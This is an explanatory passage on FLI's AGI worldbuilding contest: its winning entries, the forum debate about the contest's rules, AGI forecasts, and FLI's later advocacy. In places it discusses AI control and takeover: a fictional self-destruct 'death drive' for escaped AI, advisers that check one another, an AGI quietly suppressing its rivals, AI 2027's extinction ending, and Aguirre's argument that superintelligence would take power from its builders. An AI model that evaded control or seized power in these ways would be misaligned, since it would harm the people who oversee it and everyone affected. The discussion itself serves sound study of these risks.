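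People raise digital persons in nurseries. Those kept under strict control become stunted or even suicidal, while those free to argue and make mistakes become contented. Riesen asked what the team would conclude if harsh treatment turned out to work better. Whitaker said he would want to understand why, but found the idea hard to believe. As adults, digital persons respect humanity somewhat as children respect their parents. They advance moral knowledge, for example by finding a third option in a dilemma where people see only two, and they finally get the world to reduce inequality. Some found their own nations. In the team's video, Kamande plays a digital person who invites humans to join her nation.

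The digital people also do not race to superintelligence. Upgrading too quickly would damage their sense of self, and thinking too fast makes them anxious. Whitaker acknowledged that the team needed something to prevent a runaway increase in computing power. Their restraint is the most important assumption, and it has to hold for every digital person. Plenty of people take mind-altering drugs or work themselves to exhaustion to get ahead, and a single digital person with the same ambition could upgrade itself past all the contented ones.

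### "AI for the People"

Chi Rainer Bornfree and Micah White are longtime activists, and White co-created the Occupy Wall Street movement. With the illustrator J.R. Harris, they imagined a world in which the US and the UK choose lawmakers by sortition, which works much like jury service. A lottery draws a panel from the whole population, experts testify, AI systems may help members find and understand the evidence, and the panel debates and decides.

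Bornfree argued in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?* that such a panel resembles the public far more closely than a parliament does, and includes people who would never think of running for office. Probability supports the first point, since if half the population are women, a random panel of 100 will have between 40 and 60 women more than 95% of the time.

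Riesen objected that random people know little about specialised subjects. The objection goes back to Plato, who thought government, like shipbuilding, should be left to experts. Bornfree replied that political questions usually have no single best answer, though a ship may have one best design, and that people learn politics by doing it. Elected senators are not experts on most subjects either and rely on witnesses. That is a fair answer, but this arrangement would move much of the power to whoever selects the witnesses and runs the AI. Bornfree said only that the AI systems would have to invent fewer facts than those of 2023.

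People have time for this because of Our Time, a social network that anonymous hackers build by taking apart the algorithms of existing platforms and reassembling them to encourage empathy. Users own their data and can sell it to advertisers or researchers, and the team counts the proceeds as a universal basic income. The sums look far too small to live on, even if users received all the revenue. Facebook took in only a little over $200 per user in the US and Canada in 2023, according to Meta's accounts. People would also have to sell their data to get the income, so those who most need the money would find it hardest to keep their data private. Bornfree did not know how the company would make a profit.

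The biggest change comes from brain implants. Researchers first test them on animals and find that the implants let them communicate with chimpanzees, then with other mammals. Eventually a person with an implant can blink to turn on translation and hear a dog's bark in English. Bornfree was unsure whether people could talk back. The discovery persuades people that human minds are not the only ones that matter, and a campaign wins legal personhood for animals. Animals can give evidence to the lawmaking panels, though Bornfree would let only humans sit on them.

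In 2025, researchers were still finding patterns in animal sounds. That April, Google announced DolphinGemma, a model that learns from recordings of wild dolphins to predict the next sound in a sequence, though predicting a sound does not show what it means. In May, Laela Sayigh's team won the first Coller Dolittle Prize for work on whistles that many dolphins share and that may function somewhat like words. To test what a sound means, biologists have to watch how the animals respond to it, which is slow even when AI sorts the recordings.

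The team's AI runs partly on servers in orbit, where no country owns them, and partly in people's implants. Bornfree's idea for alignment is that an AI living in a human body would want the planet to stay habitable. Riesen asked why it would not consider itself to live in orbit instead. Bornfree answered that it would enjoy the body's senses, but admitted that serious conflicts of interest would remain. Everything else in this world depends on that answer, which is weak. An AI could value human senses without caring what the humans want, and might look after their bodies as a farmer looks after livestock.

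### "Computing Counsel"

Mark L, Patrick B and Natalia C imagine a world where every person has a group of AI advisers, which begin as filters to defend against advertising. Mark explained how they work in the Future of Life Institute's *What if AI advisors helped us make better decisions?*. When someone wants trousers, their filter collects data from other people's filters on how similar purchases turned out. It then updates its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

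Suppose 90% of buyers like good trousers, 30% like bad ones, and the filter starts at even odds. One satisfied buyer raises the chance that the trousers are good to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%. An advertisement alone leaves the chance at 50% if makers of good and bad trousers are equally likely to run one. Advertising stops being profitable, and the websites it funded disappear. AI systems then write a new page for each reader, which makes errors harder to spot because no two people see the same text. Mark suggested having systems with competing incentives check each other, but did not think this would be easy.

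Entertainment also becomes personal, and some people develop "art paralysis syndrome" and cannot stop watching. Mark pictured something like a Netflix series tuned to one viewer, and had in mind reports of gamers who played *World of Warcraft* until they died. A neurochemical treatment can remove the craving, and a movement of "neo-ascetics" who oppose indulgence in such media uses the same treatment to remove sexual desire. Riesen worried that people who can edit their wants will all edit them the same way. Mark shared the worry but hoped the advisers would steer people towards unusual hobbies, because varied experience is useful.

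Wealth spreads because companies are greedy. Their customers have so little left to spend that the companies lobby for redistribution, as long as it hurts their competitors more than themselves. For example, a tax might take $10 million from one company and $14 million from its rival and give the $24 million to customers, who spend it equally at both. The first company gets $12 million back, so it is $2 million ahead before the cost of the goods. The rival then lobbies for a tax that does the reverse, and the public gains from both. Mark accepted that this fails if one company dominates. It also fails if the companies notice that they would all do better by lobbying for no tax.

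People take longer to learn how to control AI. Early developers install a "death drive", an urge to self-destruct that operators must constantly hold back, so that any system that escapes them will destroy itself. One system misjudges where it ends and destroys others like it. Mark repeatedly called this a bad alignment strategy, and people in the story later regard it as a moral tragedy.

The eventual replacement is a "parliament" inside each adviser, in which several subsystems, none of them conscious, compete to decide what it does next. They run on chips that cannot rewrite themselves or easily make copies. Several advisers serve each person, who stays in charge, and if one starts to grab resources, the others punish it. After years of good advice, people who once resented AI for taking their jobs come to see their advisers as friends who deserve rights. Most also have 20 to 100 human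 friends and care more about impressing them than about fame.

The arrangement is safe only while the advisers keep checking one another. Mark had no good answer for what happens if one subsystem becomes slightly smarter than the rest and takes over their goals, and he called this part of the design "a hand wave". Advisers that all learned from similar data might also share a fault, and then none of them would detect it in the others. Their owner would also struggle to detect it, having come to rely on them for news, shopping and company.

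## Objections, replies and reception

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. Many of its readers already worried about AI, and the post drew 55 comments. Some commenters were pleased, but the longest exchanges were about whether anyone could write an honest entry. Anthony Aguirre answered for FLI, and his replies are collected on the forum in *All of aaguirre's Comments + Replies*.

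### Five years of AGI and the same great powers

The first critic expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a singularity, in which technology changes so fast that the world becomes unrecognisable. If that is right, no story that follows the rules can be plausible, because the uneasy balance between the US, the EU and China would no longer exist by 2045. Another commenter feared that stories set in a world with that balance would teach readers false assumptions.

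Aguirre replied that FLI wanted a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting, so it had kept most of the world as it was. He added that a fast takeoff was not guaranteed, citing Metaculus, a forecasting site that he co-founded, according to the aaguirre profile. Forecasters there gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff lasting more than five years. That makes the premise possible, but leaves about an 80% chance of a takeoff of five years or less.

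Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, offered a better defence. He pointed out that even a world heading for a singularity could meet the rules, if takeoff is slow and people use the word "AGI" early enough:

1. A slow takeoff includes an eight-year doubling of the economy, at about 9% growth a year (1.09 multiplied by itself eight times is roughly 2).
2. Suppose growth reaches 9% halfway through that doubling, and call the AI of that moment AGI. Four years of the doubling remain.
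3. The next doubling takes two years, which makes six.
4. A doubling in half a year follows, and the singularity comes after that.

This leaves more than six years between AGI and the singularity, and the contest required only five. Shah called 9% growth roughly double the current rate, but it is closer to triple.

The fit is tight, however. If AGI arrives at the start of 2040 and growth is steady within each doubling, the two-year doubling begins in 2044, with growth of about 41% a year. By the start of 2045 the world economy is twice as large as it was in 2040. Great powers might keep their balance through that, but that would need explaining. The forum user Czynski made the same point without the calculation, in a post collected in *All of Czynski's Comments + Replies*. Czynski argued that even an eight-year doubling would cause massive disruption, and that the rules described a world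 with no takeoff at all.

Other commenters looked for loopholes. The user kokotajlod, apparently the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, asked whether FLI would accept a world in which AGI holds all the real power but releases new technology slowly because humans asked it to, and leaves many decisions to the old governments because people still want them to matter. Jackson Wagner, who later entered the contest, thought this was one of the more plausible ways to satisfy the rules and suggested others. AGI might stop improving at a convenient level, which Wagner considered very unlikely. The world might also be in a slow takeoff that ends in disaster in 2050, so an entry ending in 2045 would show only the pleasant part. Wagner thought this quite likely but against the spirit of the contest.

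Wagner also imagined asking an aligned superintelligence only for 15% growth a year for 30 years and no big wars. Czynski answered that even this would transform world politics, and the arithmetic supports that, since the economy would become about 66 times larger. Czynski added that an AGI with such modest orders could not stop a second developer from building one with more ambitious orders. Another user, Robert Kralisch, thought the first AGI could suppress its rivals without anyone noticing much. If so, the balance between the US, the EU and China would be mostly for show, as it is in Kokotajlo's version.

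So the rules are consistent, but a world that follows them needs something to slow AGI down or hide its power. Several winning entries provide this. DeepMind locks Siren away in "Hall of Mirrors", running costs keep AGI scarce in "Crossing Points", and a treaty caps growth in "Peace Through Prophecy".

Mako Yass, the eventual winner, announced plans to enter in the same thread and called the five-year puzzle fairly trivial to get past. In the Future of Life Institute's interview, Yass said the contest appealed mainly because other people had claimed the task was impossible. Yass thought they "had a really good point, but there were holes in it".

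### Planning for a mild virus

Kokotajlo's own objection was more damaging. He accepted asking for good futures, but whether the future goes well depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how fast takeoff is, how hard alignment is, and whether AI causes a frightening but survivable accident in time to warn people. Writers who need a happy ending will assume whatever facts make one possible, and readers who use their stories as plans will prepare for the wrong conditions.

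He compared this to asking people in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. They would describe a virus less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and masks and vaccines that worked better. A government that planned from those stories might impose lockdowns harsh enough to do economic and psychological damage, but too mild to control the virus.

As a remedy, he proposed that entrants start from a realistic situation and then describe actions that lead to a good result. The actions could be extremely hard, since people can still aim at something hard. He wanted judges to mark down any entry that played on "easy mode". He thought it even more important to warn the people who hoped to learn from the entries, including FLI.

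Aguirre agreed that the interesting cases are those where things go well "due to agency rather than luck", and said FLI would consider adjusting the rules. The only later change marked in the launch post is the January note about working out how the world avoids wars and upsets of power. The note partly addresses Kokotajlo's objection, but it does not tell entrants not to alter the background facts.

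The winning worlds show that Kokotajlo was right to worry. In "Core Central" and "Peace Through Prophecy", people get their warning by luck, since the runaway AI systems destroy nothing essential and the Flash Crash War stops after a day. "To Light" comes closer to what Kokotajlo asked for, because Yass assumed an abrupt and dangerous arrival of AGI and then had researchers look for a warning by reading the AI's expectations. They still need luck for the reading to work, but they can improve their chances by doing the research. Vassar also followed the advice in part, by putting rough probabilities on the assumptions in "Hall of Mirrors".

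Wagner, by then a finalist, returned to the thread and reported that many entries were surprisingly gloomy about big companies and the climate, yet treated alignment as easy because their writers did not know it was hard. Kokotajlo had expected wishful thinking, but unfamiliarity with the subject could produce the same error.

### Does a familiar future mislead people?

Czynski thought the whole project was harmful, arguing that any truly good future would frighten people today, just as the present would amaze and disgust Benjamin Franklin, an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Eutopia is Scary*. In Czynski's view, FLI was asking for pictures of an impossible future by requiring familiar countries and gradual change. Czynski said that showing these pictures to the public would be lying, and that FLI might come to believe them and choose its projects accordingly. Czynski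 urged entrants to break the rules.

As part of this argument, Czynski said that the rules assumed gradual progress by many similar developers, when most of the big advances so far had come from DeepMind alone. Later events have weakened this point. ChatGPT came from OpenAI, and several companies now compete to build the most advanced models.

Wagner replied that the contest was about 2045, not the final state of civilisation, and that people with an aligned AGI would probably ask it to take them to the stranger future slowly. If a future really is both good and frightening, though, its supporters could hide it, lie about it, or describe it so alarmingly that everyone votes against it. Wagner thought all three were wrong, and that an honest description should convey that the future is good while admitting that it is odd. A time traveller who told America's founders only that people now sit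 in front of machines all day and eat food from factories would be accurate but misleading.

Czynski did not accept that such a description must exist, because a life that is good for greatly altered people may be impossible to describe in a way that appeals to us. This objection is fair for the distant future but weaker for 2045, when most of today's adults would still be alive and could say what they wanted.

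Wagner distinguished a story with a 30% chance of coming true from one with a 0.001% chance, which could mislead readers unless it worked out a path to its goal. An ambitious rocket company's business plan is also unlikely to come true, but it gives people something to work on. Wagner conceded one serious danger. The most likely route to a good 2045 might be something FLI would not want to publish, such as a secret group at one laboratory controlling events. Entrants would then write about governments cooperating because it sounds better. That may have happened, since the winning worlds rely far more on treaties and alliances than on secret groups.

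### The premise against other forecasts

The contest assumed AGI by 2040. Forecasts fall on both sides of that date, partly because forecasters mean different things by AGI.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%. He means a minimal version of AGI, a system that can do the kinds of thinking an ordinary person can. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 AI researchers about a much harder milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of that by 2047. When the question was about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date moved to 2116, so wording alone can shift a forecast by decades.

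The contest's AGI had to match a human in every task, so it is closer to the machines that outperform workers at every task than to Legg's minimum. But definitions do not explain the whole gap, because Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and still puts its arrival at about 2030 or soon after.

If the surveyed researchers are right about 2047, the eight worlds may be set too early, because there is a slightly better than even chance that no AI will outperform workers at every task by 2045. If Legg or Hassabis is right, 2045 still fits the rules, which said AGI had existed for *at least* five years. But AGI in 2028 would mean 17 years of it by 2045. Shah's arithmetic accounts for a little over six, so an entrant would need a much stronger brake, and the first objection becomes harder to answer.

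Kokotajlo later worked on a project that used nearly the opposite method. For *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, he, Scott Alexander and three others started from the present and repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next. In their scenario, AI takes over its own research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the leading company slows down and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The writers recommended neither ending. When asked about their aims in a podcast interview, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander and Kokotajlo said the hard part was that "we also want to be right". They also admitted that forecasts like theirs usually end in humiliation.

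FLI's entrants started from a fixed ending and had to work out how the world could reach it. The contest allowed unlikely steps as long as they were possible, whereas an unlikely step counts as a mistake in a forecast like *AI 2027*. Both kinds of story include so many events that neither will come true in detail. A forecast is more useful for deciding what to prepare for, but it helps less with deciding what to aim at. Few people, for example, would choose either of the two endings of *AI 2027*.

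### Hope, attitudes and policy

FLI hoped that attractive futures would change how people think about AI, but its launch post included no plan for measuring whether they did. According to FLI's episode on the "Core Central" world, Lara Mani, who brought the team together, studies how to communicate existential risk. She argues for pairing risk with hope, as FLI did.

Research on other subjects gives this some support. In *Fear Won't Do It* (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole found that frightening images of climate change caught people's attention but tended to leave them feeling that they could do little about it. In *Functions of Utopia* (2018), Julian Fernando and colleagues found that thinking about an ideal society made people more willing to engage with changing their own. But the participants imagined their own ideal society, so they were more like the 352 contest entrants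 than like podcast listeners, who hear about someone else's.

A guest on the "Core Central" episode said that people associate optimism about technology with a certain kind of Silicon Valley libertarian, and wanted a wider range of hopeful visions. The contest did provide a wider range. Its winners included a Kenyan team, two activists who want lawmaking by lottery, and Vassar, who is not much of an optimist.

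Mani also warned that recommendations from scenario exercises often fail to reach policy. FLI had hoped to do better because its 2019 summit had produced the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to their users. FLI does not appear to have credited any later policy proposal to a contest entry. One commenter asked for a retrospective on the contest, but FLI does not seem to have written one. The podcast comes closest, but Riesen's friendly questions were not designed to test whether the contest had worked.

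### Audience and press

Posts about the project scored lower on the forum at each stage. The launch post had 87 points by late 2022, Wagner's guide to the finalists reached 44, and Wagner's October 2023 announcement of the podcast got 18. The announcement also got 9 points on LessWrong, a related site. Points come from readers' votes, so they measure approval within one small community.

The guide was also the closest thing to a review, although a contestant wrote it. Wagner's four favourites won first prize, both second prizes and one of the third prizes, and a commenter congratulated Wagner on the prediction. At least one widely read later post, *GDP per capita in 2050* (May 2024, score 130), linked to the guide.

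Outside the forum, IEEE Spectrum's article was the most substantial coverage. The Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* gave Aguirre and Yelizarova a special episode, and Foresight for Development's *FLI Opens the Worldbuilding Contest* repeated the announcement largely in FLI's words. CSER, where most of the "Core Central" team worked, called it the "FHI" contest in its notice, confusing FLI with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

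Play counts are low where they are public. On the hosting service Zencastr, "To Light" had 78 plays and "Core Central" had 33, though the two are not comparable because the "Core Central" count is older. Both counts leave out Apple Podcasts and Spotify. The Future of Life Institute also put "Core Central" in its main podcast feed, which has a separate count. The true audience was certainly larger, but its size can't be determined from these figures.

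### What FLI did next

Aguirre had described the contest as the first step in a bigger programme, with other sets of rules to follow, but FLI's next big creative contests had a different purpose. FLI's *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* offered $50,000 in 2024 for work explaining superintelligence and its risks. This was close to Wagner's 2022 suggestion that FLI might balance its hopeful contest with one about how everything could go wrong. In 2025, FLI's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* offered more than $100,000 for digital media based on an essay by Aguirre. The organisers' forum post about it, *Creative contest to raise awareness of AI existential risks*, offered a $30 voucher for each referred person who took part.

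FLI's hopeful work on AI overlapped with its warnings. In March 2023, six months before the podcast began, it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Aguirre later wrote on the forum that this pause "should still happen" and last until there is a way to assure safety. In early 2024, FLI continued the contest's hopeful side by offering grants for research on how AI could help with problems such as poverty and on institutions that could govern AI.

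FLI's position has since become stricter. Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for AI tools that people control and against building systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Several of the winning worlds depend on the kind of system that Aguirre rejects. In October 2025 FLI organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The speed of AI development after ChatGPT is a more obvious reason for this change, and nothing suggests that the contest led to it.

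The first of the contest's fourteen questions was how people had kept AGI safe and under control. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (November 2025) argues that on the present path people would not keep control of superintelligent systems, because such systems would take power from their builders.
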